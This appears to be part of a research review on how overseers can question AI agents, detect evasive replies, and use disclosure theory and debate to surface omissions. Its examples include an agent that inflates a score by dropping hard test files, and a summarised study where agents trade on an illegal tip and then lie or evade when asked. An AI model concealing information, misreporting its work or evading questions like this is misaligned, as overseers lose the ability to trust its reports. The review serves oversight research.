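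## Can models ask good questions about a thinly argued point?

The complaint-sorting agent claims, without support, that its gain will carry over to new complaints. If nobody gathered evidence for this claim, an overseer can't learn from a log or transcript what evidence was needed. The overseer has to work that out and ask for it.

### Questions that fit the argument

In a 2008 book, Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno catalogued common patterns of everyday reasoning, called *argumentation schemes*. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on making AI agents' reasoning auditable, counts about sixty of them. An argument that fits a scheme gives its conclusion only provisional support. Each scheme comes with *critical questions* about where that kind of argument tends to fail. For an argument from expert opinion, one such question is whether whoever paraphrased the expert left out important qualifications.

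*Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) sets out the scheme for arguing from cause to effect. The table shows the scheme and applies it to the agent's claim.

| | Scheme | The agent's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Generally, if A happens, B happens | Generally, a model that scores higher on a test also sorts new complaints better |
| Premise | In this case, A happens | The new model scored higher on the test |
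| Conclusion | In this case, B happens | The new model will sort new complaints better |
| Critical question | How strong is the generalisation? | How often have gains like this one carried over to new complaints? |
| Critical question | Could other factors in this case interfere with B? | Is there anything about this test that could stop the gain carrying over? |

An overseer can fill in this template without knowing much about sorting complaints. An honest answer to the last question would reveal the two dropped files, since new complaints will include hard ones like those the agent removed.

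The choice of scheme affects how quickly the questions lead to the problem. The agent's argument also fits the scheme for arguing from a sign, because it treats the higher score as a sign of a better model. A critical question for that scheme is whether something else would account for the sign more reliably. In this case, the question is "Could anything other than a better model explain the higher score?", which leads almost directly to the files.

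### What models ask

Calvo Figueras and Agerri asked models to read an argument and write critical questions about it. They used 21 passages from US election debates and a radio discussion programme. They produced 129 questions by filling in templates, and two models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, wrote another 495.

Only 137 of the models' questions, or 28%, were relevant to the passage and clearly able to weaken one of its arguments. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could not assess questions about arguments that their annotations didn't cover. The main failures are easy to recognise in the setting of an agent's report:

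| Failure | Invented example for the complaint-sorting report |
|---|---|
| Too general | What assumptions does this report make? |
| Introduces a concept foreign to the text | Does the new model comply with privacy law? |
| Attacks a claim that nobody made | Why does the agent believe its model never makes mistakes? |
| Only tests reading comprehension | By how much did accuracy rise? |

Explaining the purpose of critical questions to the models made some of these failures more common. The share of questions too general to be relevant rose from 0% to 33% for Zephyr and from 3% to 12% for Llama 2. However, the explanation roughly halved the share of questions that challenged claims nobody had made.

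Calvo Figueras and Agerri also sorted the valid questions by what they were about.

| Subject of the question | From the templates | From the models |
|---|---|---|
| Link between premises and conclusion | 27% | 21% |
| Evidence | 24% | 27% |
| Exceptions | 18% | 3% |
| Consequences | 11% | 17% |
| Reliability of a source | 11% | 3% |
| Definitions | 0% | 16% |

The templates most often produced questions about links between premises and conclusions, while the models most often asked for evidence, but these differences are small. The gap in questions about exceptions is much larger, and it matters more for the complaint-sorting report, where the weakness lies in something unusual about this particular test. The models also asked for definitions, which no template covers, and only a quarter of their valid questions matched one from a template. An overseer would therefore do better to use both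 templates and models. The percentages for the templates depend on which schemes happened to occur in the 21 passages.

### How researchers score the questions

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, built a larger test from 220 passages and nearly 5,000 questions. Journalists and fact-checkers gave each question one of three labels:

- **Useful**, if its answer could potentially challenge an argument in the passage;
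- **Unhelpful**, if the question is valid but its answer is unlikely to challenge anything;
- **Invalid**, if it has one of the failures in the table of examples above or is unrelated to the passage.

The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 in the last trial round. They labelled 61% of the questions useful.

A model taking the test writes three questions about each of 34 passages, and its score is the share of those questions that are useful. Each new question gets the same label as the existing question that asks for the same information. A question with no match counts as not useful, so the scores are probably a little low.

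The best of the 11 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 56.7% across three ways of matching questions. GPT-4o averaged 53.7%, and the weakest model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 41.8%. These models are all old now, and today's best would probably score higher.

About half of the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two stock templates, such as asking what evidence the speaker gives for a claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked similar questions but chose better claims to ask about, which suggests that a stock question can be good if the critic chooses the right claim.

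Models were very poor at recognising useful questions. The researchers gave three models the labelling guidelines and asked them to label questions directly. Agreement with human labels was barely better than chance, with a kappa no higher than 0.1. Rewording the instructions, adding examples and fine-tuning the models made almost no difference.

### Proposing eight questions and choosing three

Thirteen teams entered a 2025 competition based on this benchmark, called CQs-Gen. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69 of the winning system's 102 questions (67.6%) were useful. For comparison, two models that the organisers gave simple prompts scored 44.1% and 52.9%.

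*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning design. One model proposed eight questions, four with the passage's argumentation schemes in its instructions and four without. A second model, told that a subject raised by several similar questions was probably important, then selected the best three. In the winning entry, GPT-4o both proposed and selected the questions.

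To see how much the selection helped, the team compared three ways of choosing from the same eight questions, using smaller models:

| Who chose the three questions | Useful |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 55.9% |
| A model | 59.3% |
| Someone who already knew the labels | 93.5% |

The model gained only 3.4 points over random choice, which fits the finding that models are bad at recognising useful questions. The 93.5% score for choosing with perfect knowledge shows how much room there is for better selection. It isn't evidence that the questions are especially good, because choosing this way would score about 97% if each of eight questions independently had a 55.9% chance of being useful.

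The competition allowed three questions per passage, but an overseer may not need to select questions so strictly, because asking an AI agent eight takes little more effort than asking three. Selection matters when someone has to check the answers or when the agent must run new tests to give them.

Favero and colleagues also found that 56.5% of the selected questions were useful with schemes for every question, 57.7% without schemes, and 62.4% with a mixture. Three of the top four teams used schemes in some way, but two other teams found too little benefit to keep them, and one of those said its questions became rigid. These results also depend on humans having already identified the schemes in each passage, which an overseer reading an agent's report would have to do itself.

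Systems made other mistakes on the lowest-scoring passages. In one, Hillary Clinton discussed a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems invented the missing context. In another, a debate moderator accused Donald Trump of lying, and many systems wrote questions that supported the moderator's claim instead of challenging it. An overseer could make the second mistake by asking an agent to elaborate on the success it reported.

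A different entry would have won under automatic scoring alone. The winning entry scored 50.0% and the runner-up 61.8%, because many of the winner's questions couldn't be matched to existing ones. People then checked the unmatched questions and found many of them useful. Automatic scoring may therefore underrate systems that ask unusual questions. This is a particular concern for overseers, because the most important question may be one that nobody has thought of before.

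### Naming what a research paper lacks

Research papers resemble agents' reports more closely than political debates do. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* tested whether models could name the weaknesses of 2,700 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, the researchers compiled about 19 limitations from the authors' admissions and human reviewers' comments. AI reviewers tend to repeat what authors disclose, so the researchers removed the authors' limitations sections before showing the papers to the models.

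Instead of asking one model for a list, they divided the work:

1. One model collected limitations that the authors had admitted elsewhere in the paper.
2. Another looked for unstated weaknesses in the methods, such as a sample that was too small.
3. A third wrote as an outside reviewer, concentrating on matters such as whether others could repeat the work.
4. A fourth compared the paper with related work that it cited.
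5. A final model merged the results and removed duplicates.

The main score, *coverage*, was the share of the compiled limitations that matched something on the model's list. With GPT-4o mini, coverage rose from 49.4% for a single request to 57.9% with the first three roles, and to 64.9% when the fourth role added the cited papers. So about half of the gain came from dividing the work, and the rest came with the extra reading. With a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, coverage rose only from 62.0% to 66.5%, and its best set-up left out the fourth role.

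Coverage, like a detection rate on its own, doesn't penalise false alarms, so a long list of common complaints could score well. In the best Llama set-up, only 36.6% of the limitations the model listed matched the compiled ones. The researchers note that an unmatched limitation may still be real, since authors and reviewers miss things too. That is fair, but it means nobody knows how many of the other 63.4% were false alarms.

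Giving Llama feedback on its drafts raised that figure from 36.6% to 44.8% but cut coverage from 66.5% to 53.8%. The researchers believe the model polished its earlier points instead of looking for new ones. This is a reason for an overseer searching for gaps not to spend too much effort refining its first few questions.

The scores group missing experiments with other limitations, such as narrow data, so they don't show how often a model would notice, for example, that an agent never tested its system on new complaints.

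### Finding the question that settles the matter

Sometimes a single answer would decide whether a claim holds. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models could find the right question when a problem lacks exactly one necessary fact. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many are left. The useful question is how many she had at first, since the problem already says how many she ate.

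More formally, each problem has a target y, a set of rules C that link the quantities, and a set of known values A. A set of unknown quantities S is *sufficient* if learning their values would determine the target:

C ∧ A ∧ Known(S) ⇒ Known(y)

In every problem that needs a question, the smallest sufficient set contains one quantity. The model chooses from a list of possible questions. If it guessed at random, it would take (n + 1) / (s + 1) attempts on average to find a correct one, where n is the number of choices and s is the number of correct ones. The egg problem has three choices, including "no question needed", and one correct answer, so the average is (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2 attempts.

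| Share of correct choices | Arithmetic in words | Arithmetic as equations | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3% | 98.0% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7% | 96.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 96.7% | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| Simple search program, ten steps deep | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 93.9% |

The arithmetic problems had three or four quantities on average, while the logic and planning problems had about 40. When Li and colleagues counted only the logic problems that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, the scores hardly changed, so the models' difficulty with logic didn't come from being unable to solve the problems.

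In the complaint-sorting report, the overseer needs to find out whether the new model is better than the old one. It can settle this by asking what share of the complaints in the second test the old model would sort correctly. The answer is 86%, the same as the new model's score. Asking how many complaints each test used would expose the gap, but it wouldn't settle whether the model had improved.

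Reports often lack several facts at once. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended QuestBench to problems with up to four missing facts and tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models almost always noticed that something was missing, and classed fewer than 1% of the incomplete logic problems as complete. But they underestimated how much was missing. When two facts were missing, their guesses were too low more than four times as often as they were too high.

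The models were also poor at identifying which facts were missing. None named the exact set in more than 40% of logic problems with two facts missing, or in more than 20% with three. Telling them how many facts to look for helped only a little. They solved the problems when given the missing facts, so the difficulty was again in knowing what to ask.

For 12 of 14 models, a bad first question did little harm if the second one succeeded. These models then got enough information almost as often as when their first question succeeded, with a difference of at most five percentage points. With the same total number of questions, models often learned more by spreading them over several turns than by asking them all together. An overseer should probably ask an agent a few questions, read the answers and then ask more.

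*LHAW* (2026) studied agents asking users for details missing from long tasks. It found that their most common fault was packing several questions into one. That would be a particular problem in oversight, because the agent being questioned could answer only the easy part. Agents also asked too little in 26% of the trials where they asked anything, and in 48% of the trials where they asked something and then failed the task. Harder tasks might explain part of that difference.

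QuestBench and its successor are easier than oversight because the model usually chooses its question from a fixed list and always gets a cooperative answer. Even then, Huang and colleagues found that good questions weren't enough. When they gave different models the same finished game of Twenty Questions, the stronger ones were better at working out the answer.

### Does a useful question expose a weak claim?

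The annotators could label a question "useful" even if it didn't address the weakest part of an argument. They judged whether its answer could challenge any of the arguments in the passage, and most passages contained several. Suppose a report makes ten claims, one of which is thinly argued. If a critic picks three claims at random and asks for evidence for each, all three questions might be labeled useful, but there is only a 30% chance that one of them is about the thinly argued claim.

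The label also depends on what an answer could show, not on what any real answer showed. "How often have gains like this one carried over?" is a good question whether the agent can cite 50 earlier cases or none. An overseer can tell the strong claim from the weak one only by the answer, and has to judge whether the agent has really answered.

The labels may even penalize questions that would uncover omissions. Annotators had to reject questions that introduced concepts absent from the text. In a debate, this rule keeps critics to the speaker's argument, but it would also exclude an overseer's question like "Did you notice any security problems on the server?", which would bring out the unreported security hole. Training a critic to score well on this benchmark could therefore make it better at probing claims and worse at asking about what an agent never mentioned.

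A direct test would use pairs of reports that make the same claim, one with good support and one without, but none of these studies did this. If a critic asked about the claim equally often in both reports, its questions would not help identify thinly supported claims.

There is some evidence that critical questions help people. Calvo Figueras and Agerri cite Musi and colleagues (2023), whose chatbot used such questions to teach people about misleading arguments. Its users became better at spotting these arguments. But the questions came from a prepared database, so the result doesn't show that questions written by a model would work as well.

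In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) asked nine recent models critical questions about their own decisions on 200 moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scheme in each argument and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the case. Two judge models then scored the answers by three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier: whether the reasons were believable, relevant to the conclusion, and together enough to support it.

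The models generally defended themselves well. When they failed, it was mostly because their reasons didn't support the conclusion enough, which is the fault in a thin argument. This is encouraging, but it is partly a result of how the criteria overlap. An irrelevant reason can't be enough to support a conclusion, so any failure of relevance should also count as a failure of support. The researchers also didn't plant any weak arguments, so the experiment can't show how many the questions would have caught.

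The same study suggests another problem for an overseer that tailors its questions to the argument in a report. For every model whose reasoning the researchers could compare with its published justification, the reasoning and the justification used different schemes in at least 20% of dilemmas. Inconsistent classification may explain some of these differences. But if they are real, an agent could defend its stated argument well without ever being asked about its actual reason.

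## Can models tell when a question has been dodged?

An evasion should be easier to detect than an omission, because the question determines what the answer should contain. If an overseer asks the complaint-sorting agent how many complaints each test used, the reply should contain two numbers. If it contains only a remark about the importance of good data, the overseer can see that something is missing, even without a log or any knowledge of complaints.

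This check shows only whether a reply answers the question. The reply "Both tests used 1,000 complaints" would easily pass despite being false. The overseer also has to think of the question first, which is often harder.

### Nine kinds of answer

Most research on evasion concerns politicians. Peter Bull reported in a 2003 book that politicians clearly answered 39% to 46% of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70% to 89% for other people. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and describes CLARITY, a competition in which teams built systems to classify US presidents' answers to interviewers.

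Each answer gets one of nine labels, grouped into three levels of clarity. According to one competing team's paper, *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a clear reply fully addresses the question, a clear non-reply openly refuses to, and an ambivalent reply allows more than one interpretation. The table shows invented replies to the question "How did the data in your two tests differ?"

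| Level | Label | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | The second test left out 100 complaints, in two files that kept causing errors. |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | The second test used only the files that loaded without errors. |
| Ambivalent | General | There are always small differences between tests. |
| Ambivalent | Partial answer | The second test was smaller. |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Data matters a great deal, which is why I checked the training labels so carefully. |
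| Ambivalent | Dodging | Accuracy is now higher than it has ever been. |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer | I'd rather not go into the details of the tests. |
| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | I don't know whether the data differed. |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Do you mean the training data or the test data? |

The ambivalent level is too broad for an overseer because it includes both implicit answers, which give the information, and dodging, which gives none. The labels also don't reflect whether a reply is true, so "I don't know" counts as a clear non-reply whether the agent never checked or is hiding what it found.

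An overseer can't recognise some partial answers from the words alone. If it asks which files the agent left out and the agent names only one of two, the reply looks complete, and the overseer still has to search for omissions.

People also find some of these distinctions difficult. Three annotators labelled the same 317 answers and almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply (kappa of 0.97). Agreement fell to between 0.65 and 0.71 for telling ambivalent replies from either of these, and to 0.43 for telling general answers from implicit ones.

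### How well do models classify presidents' answers?

The teams had 3,448 labelled answers to learn from, and the final test used 237 new ones. Systems were scored on *macro-F1*, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A system got credit for matching any annotator's label, which makes the scores somewhat generous.

The best system scored 0.89 on the three levels and 0.68 on the nine labels. The runners-up scored 0.85 and 0.61. Thomas and colleagues originally compared these results with a trained model that scored 0.68 on both tasks, which made the nine-label result look like no progress. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran Tan and Dinh Thien, 2026) reports that they later revised the comparison scores to 0.82 and 0.57. Against the revised scores, the best system was ahead by 7 points on the levels and 11 on the labels.

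Tran Tan and Dinh Thien also break down the results of their own best set-up, which used Grok-4-Fast with reasoning on an earlier set of 308 answers:

| Label | F1 |
|---|---|
| Clarification | 1.00 |
| Claims ignorance | 0.82 |
| Explicit | 0.73 |
| Declining to answer | 0.72 |
| General | 0.32 |
| Deflection | 0.31 |
| Implicit | 0.31 |
| Dodging | 0.30 |
| Partial answer | 0.13 |

The model was good at recognising open refusals but poor at recognising answers that only seem to address the question. It scored lowest on partial answers, though these made up 2.3% of the training data, so that score is probably based on very few cases.

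Some of these mistakes would hardly matter in oversight. If a critic calls a dodge a deflection, the overseer will ask again either way. Calling a dodge an implicit answer is worse, because the overseer may treat the question as at least partly answered. Grok-4-Fast identified only 19% of the dodges, and its most common wrong label for them was "implicit". It also labelled 42% of implicit answers as explicit. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien suspect that the model often treated staying on topic as a sign of directness. If so, an agent could dodge a question undetected by talking about the right subject.

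The winning team's system first chose one of the nine labels, then used it to determine the clarity level. Thomas and colleagues conclude that models judge clarity more reliably this way. Sage and Greco (2026), in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, trained smaller models and found almost no difference between this approach and choosing the clarity level directly. The winner's advantage may therefore have come from its elaborate prompts, which had the model recheck doubtful cases.

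Detailed definitions seem to help general-purpose models. Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, asked GPT-5 to choose among the three levels. Its score rose from 64.4 to 71.5 out of 100 after they refined the prompt, mainly by describing the kinds of answer that belong to each level. Models also did better when they saw everything the interviewer had said before the answer, not just the question. An overseer could easily use both detailed definitions and this fuller context.

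### Training a small model to spot evasion

Ma, Lin and Yang (2026), in *EvasionBench*, studied earnings calls, in which financial analysts question a company's executives. Starting from 22.7 million questions and answers recorded between 2002 and 2022, they built a training set of 84,000 and a test set of 1,000. They used three categories:

- **Direct**: the answer explicitly and completely addresses the question.
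- **Intermediate**: the answer gives related information but sidesteps what the analyst asked.
- **Fully evasive**: the executive ignores the question, refuses to answer or changes the subject.

They had tried five categories first, but people agreed too little about them.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash separately labelled each training answer, and Ma and colleagues kept the labels on which the two models agreed. In the 3,645 cases where the models disagreed, they and GPT-5.2 voted on which label was better. Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, first on 60,000 answers with undisputed labels and then on 24,000 that included the disputed cases. They called the result Eva-4B and tested it against human experts' labels.

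| F1 by category | Qwen3-4B, before training | Eva-4B | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully evasive | 62.3 | 92.4 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| Intermediate | 33.3 | 80.1 | 78.3 | 79.3 | 76.1 |
| Direct | 7.3 | 82.2 | 84.6 | 82.4 | 75.4 |
| Average of the three (macro-F1) | 34.3 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 80.9 |

The three categories were equally common, so random guessing would score about 33. Before training, the small model scored barely higher than that. After training, it matched Gemini and Opus, roughly as expected, since it had learned from their labels. The result shows that a cheap model can replace expensive ones for this job, but not that training produces a better detector than the models that supplied the labels.

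Models may not have much room to improve on this test. A second person labelled 100 of the test answers and agreed with the first on 89. Ten of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate category, which was also the hardest for most of the models.

Outright evasion seems to be much easier to detect than omissions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are fully evasive. If Eva-4B's precision and recall on fully evasive replies are both about 92%, it wrongly flags around 4% of other replies. It would then catch about 92 of the evasive replies and wrongly flag about 34 others. At the same base rate, the closed checks on medical notes would catch only about a quarter of the omissions, though with somewhat fewer false flags. The gap is large, though the materials are too different for an exact comparison.

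Eva-4B's most common mistake was to treat cautious answers as evasive. Just over half of its 152 errors were direct answers that it labelled "intermediate", typically because they were hedged. In one case, an analyst asked whether something was still expected to happen, and the executive answered "We do expect it to occur soon". The human label was "direct", but the model chose "intermediate".

This mistake could harm oversight. An honest agent should say "probably" when it isn't sure, and a detector that penalises this would favour agents that sound certain. Some judges already give agents higher scores for confident wording.

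The model also made the opposite mistake. When analysts asked for a number, executives sometimes listed specific actions instead, and the model accepted the detail as a direct answer. An agent that is asked how many complaints it left out could do the same, describing its data cleaning at length without giving the number.

### Asking again

After an evasive reply, the overseer can repeat the part of the question that the agent didn't answer. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) includes an example from a murder trial. A prosecutor asked an expert witness how many states and how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. The witness said no state had ever done so. The prosecutor asked again, "How many courts?", and the witness conceded that in one case a line of testimony relying on his own had been rejected.

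The first answer may well have been true, but it covered only half of the question. The prosecutor could follow up without knowing about the rejection, as long as he noticed that the witness had said nothing about courts.

Zheng and colleagues collected cross-examinations from three well-known American trials. Human annotators judged about 800 turns, marking whether each answer was relevant and whether it helped or hurt the witness's side. The researchers then gave the same task to a dozen models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

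The models agreed well with people on whether an answer was relevant, with an average kappa of 0.80, although the rarity of irrelevant answers inflates this figure. On whether an answer helped or hurt the witness, the average kappa was only 0.14, compared with 0.59 among the annotators. Models trained to reason often did worse than their ordinary counterparts. In one case, a lawyer asked a flight attendant whether she had falsified an incident report, and she replied that a colleague had once "corrected" one. GPT-4o noticed the deflection but judged that the answer had hurt her, when it had helped her avoid the charge.

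These models are old, and newer ones may understand such exchanges better. If the weakness persists, an AI overseer would often notice that a reply is irrelevant without seeing what the agent gains by it. It could still repeat the question, but with many evasive replies and limited time, it would have trouble deciding which ones to pursue.

#### What if the agent keeps concealing?

Direct questions sometimes work very well, as they did with the coding agents that left so much out of their reports. An agent with something to hide may respond differently.

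In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents in a simulated investment firm. The agents received a confidential tip about a merger that would be illegal to trade on. After the trade, they reported their reasons to a manager. If the report concealed the tip, the manager asked whether they had known about the merger beforehand. The researchers tested seven models, as single agents and in teams of three.

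| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Concealed the tip in the report, among those that traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept concealing it when asked, among those that had concealed it | 96.5% | 99.8% |

Asking almost never brought out the truth. The averages include some runs in which the instructions encouraged the agents to cheat and lie, and others that threatened them with deletion. Among single agents, 7% of all runs ended in continued deception under instructions to behave ethically, compared with 60% under the most ruthless instructions. The models were also fairly old, with downloadable weights. Even so, the contrast with the coding agents suggests that a follow-up question works better on an agent that failed to mention something than on one that has decided to hide it.

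In one run, a single agent using Llama-3.1-8B told the manager that it had used "publicly available market data". Its private reasoning shows that it meant to avoid mentioning the tip. When asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it replied that its decisions were "based solely on the publicly available market data". Onyame and colleagues present this as concealment by omission, but the word "solely" also makes the reply false.

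An overseer could have caught that reply without knowing about the tip, because the manager had asked a yes-or-no question and the agent gave neither answer. A team using Gemma-3-27B answered the same question by claiming "absolutely no prior knowledge". That was a lie, but an evasion detector would classify it as a clear reply. The overseer would need the agents' log or other evidence to expose it.

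The researchers also trained the agents on general examples of honesty, none of which involved trading. The share of all single-agent runs that ended in continued deception fell from 31% to 16%, and a second stage of training cut it to 6%. Much of the first drop came because more agents either avoided the illegal trade or reported it honestly. Among those that still concealed the tip in their reports, about 84% kept concealing it when asked, so the training didn't make the manager's question much more effective.

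#### Does the form of the question matter?

Lawyers believe that it does. Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, built an AI witness on which lawyers can practise taking depositions, the questioning under oath that happens before a trial. The program tracks six qualities of the witness, including composure, knowledge and talkativeness, and updates them after every question. One input is a stress score:

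stress = 0.5 × pressure + 0.3 × sensitivity + 0.2 × leading

Pressure depends on how the question is worded, and sensitivity depends on its topic. The last term is 1 if the question is leading, meaning that it suggests its own answer, and 0 otherwise. With a pressure of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.5, an open question produces a stress of 0.30 and a leading question produces 0.50. Pressure makes the witness less cooperative and more rigid, while leading questions make it talk less.

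Vetticaden and colleagues found that the witness's behaviour changed with the form of the question. But they had written that effect into the program, so the result mainly confirms that the program works as designed. It is weak evidence about how real witnesses behave, and weaker still about AI agents, which may not become rattled or defensive.

The form of a question probably matters for agents because evasion is easier to spot when the question is narrow. An agent can respond to "Was there anything unusual about the data?" with a vague reply that sounds like an answer. "Did both tests use the same 1,000 complaints?" calls for a yes or a no, so any other reply is plainly an evasion. The narrower question also forces a dishonest agent to make a definite claim, which the overseer can check against the log.

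A leading question such as "You left out some data, didn't you?" is riskier. An agent inclined to agree with its questioner might confess to something it never did. A judge can report more errors when it is told that errors are present than when it is asked to check for them, and agents may be just as suggestible about their own work.

### Would these detectors work on AI agents?

CLARITY and EvasionBench both consist entirely of human speech. Ma and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to political interviews and legal depositions, but they did not test this. Sage and Greco trained models on executives' answers from earnings calls before training them on presidents' answers. The extra step brought no consistent improvement and made training less stable, so training on executives' answers may not help much with AI agents' answers either.

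Agents may also evade questions differently from politicians, who often change the subject. An agent may instead give a long, well-organised reply that leaves out only the fact the overseer wanted. Both benchmarks include some long answers, but neither shows how well a detector would work on an agent's technical explanations.

The trading experiment does use replies from AI agents, and its judge agreed with a human annotator in every case the researchers checked. But the researchers had told the judge that the agent knew about the merger, so the judge only had to decide whether the reply admitted this, which is much easier than an overseer's task.

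The same transcripts could provide a fairer test. A judge would see the manager's question and the agent's reply, but not what the agent knew, and would say whether the reply answers the question. The test should also include honest agents that answer cautiously, to measure false alarms. Researchers could score evasive replies separately from flat denials, since only evasion can be recognised from the question and reply alone.

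## Do debate and cross-examination bring out what an agent left out?

An overseer often doesn't know what to ask, and even a good question can get a false answer. Another approach is to make the agent worse off if it leaves something out. In 1981 two economists worked out when a seller will reveal a product's faults even if nobody asks. AI researchers have since proposed having a second AI argue against the first in front of a judge.

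### When silence gives an agent away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can say as little as it likes, but it can't lie. If it says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If it says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

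This argument is called *unravelling*, and it also applies to an agent. Suppose the complaint-sorting agent has rerun both models on all 1,000 complaints, so it knows how much better the new one is. The gain is 0, 3 or 6 percentage points, and the judge considers these equally likely. The agent can show the result or withhold it, but can't fake it. It wants the judge's estimate of the gain to be as high as possible.

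1. If agents kept silent whatever they had found, the judge would credit silence with the average gain, 3 points. An agent with a gain of 6 does better by showing its result.
2. Silence now means a gain of 0 or 3, so the judge credits it with 1.5 points. An agent with a gain of 3 does better by showing its result.
3. Only agents with no gain still keep silent, and the judge credits them with 0.

The judge learns the truth in all three cases without asking a question or opening the log. Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who decides which facts about a product to report. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" because the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable.

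The argument depends on several assumptions:

- the agent can't lie, and showing evidence costs it nothing;
- the judge knows which verdict the agent wants;
- the judge knows that the agent has the evidence;
- the judge draws the sceptical conclusion.

The third assumption often fails for AI agents. Suppose only half of all agents run the full comparison. The others have nothing to show, and their average gain is also 3 points. If agents that found no gain keep silent, the judge should credit silence with:

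(1/2 × 3 + 1/6 × 0) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 2.25 points

An agent with a gain of 3 still shows its result. But an agent with no gain now gets credit for 2.25 points, because the judge can't distinguish it from agents that never checked. If 90% of agents ran the comparison, a silent agent would get credit for only 0.75 points. An overseer can therefore make silence more informative by requiring the comparison before the work begins.

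Milgrom points out that his model makes an even stronger assumption, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A complete log might let an overseer verify the same statement from an agent.

He also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst one reported. If an agent ran ten tests and its report has room for three, a sceptical overseer should expect to see the best three. It can infer that the other seven were no better than those, but not how bad they were.

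This kind of selection may matter more than outright silence. In an experiment by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), an informed sender chose which pieces of genuine evidence to show a receiver. Selection often distorted communication more than concealment did. Some senders also disclosed more than the theory predicts, apparently because they disliked deceiving people.

Scepticism also works only on subjects the judge has in mind, so it can't expose a pure omission such as the security hole. A judge who assumed the worst about every subject a report didn't mention would have to reject every report.

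### Are judges sceptical enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with people. In a simple game, senders could disclose private information to receivers or keep quiet. They disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average.

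An agent can benefit from withholding information when the judge is too trusting. If a judge always credited silence with 3 points, an agent with no gain would get 3 points it hadn't earned, and only agents with a gain of 6 would have a reason to disclose. AI judges may be too trusting as well, since the small models that Min and colleagues tested often took silence as a "no" when they shouldn't have.

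A judge can reach the right estimate without being suspicious of either side if the agent faces an opponent with the same evidence. Suppose both know the result of the full comparison, and the agent wants the judge's estimate to be high while the opponent wants it to be low. If neither shows the result, the judge guesses a gain of 3 points. The agent will show the result if the true gain is 6, and the opponent will show it if the true gain is 0. If the true gain is 3, the judge's guess is already right.

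*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when competition between interested parties brings out what one of them left out. A well-informed and sophisticated judge may not need competition, while competition is generally not enough for a judge who lacks either quality. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the judge can manage with less knowledge and sophistication.

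An experiment by Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, gives some support to the idea that competition brings out omitted information. Sellers disclosed more when they had competitors, and buyers partly allowed for selective reporting. However, rival sellers are only loosely comparable to debaters, who want opposite verdicts on the same report.

### Debate and consultancy

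Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018, in which two equally capable AIs argue before a less capable judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe the hope that both debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it, with no opponent. The difference matters a great deal for omissions. Suppose the question is whether the new complaint-sorting model is better than the old one:

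| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who has read the log | The agent | The agent and its opponent |
| Who gains if the dropped files come up | Nobody who has read the log | The opponent |
| What the judge has to do | Think of the right question | Check what the opponent points out |

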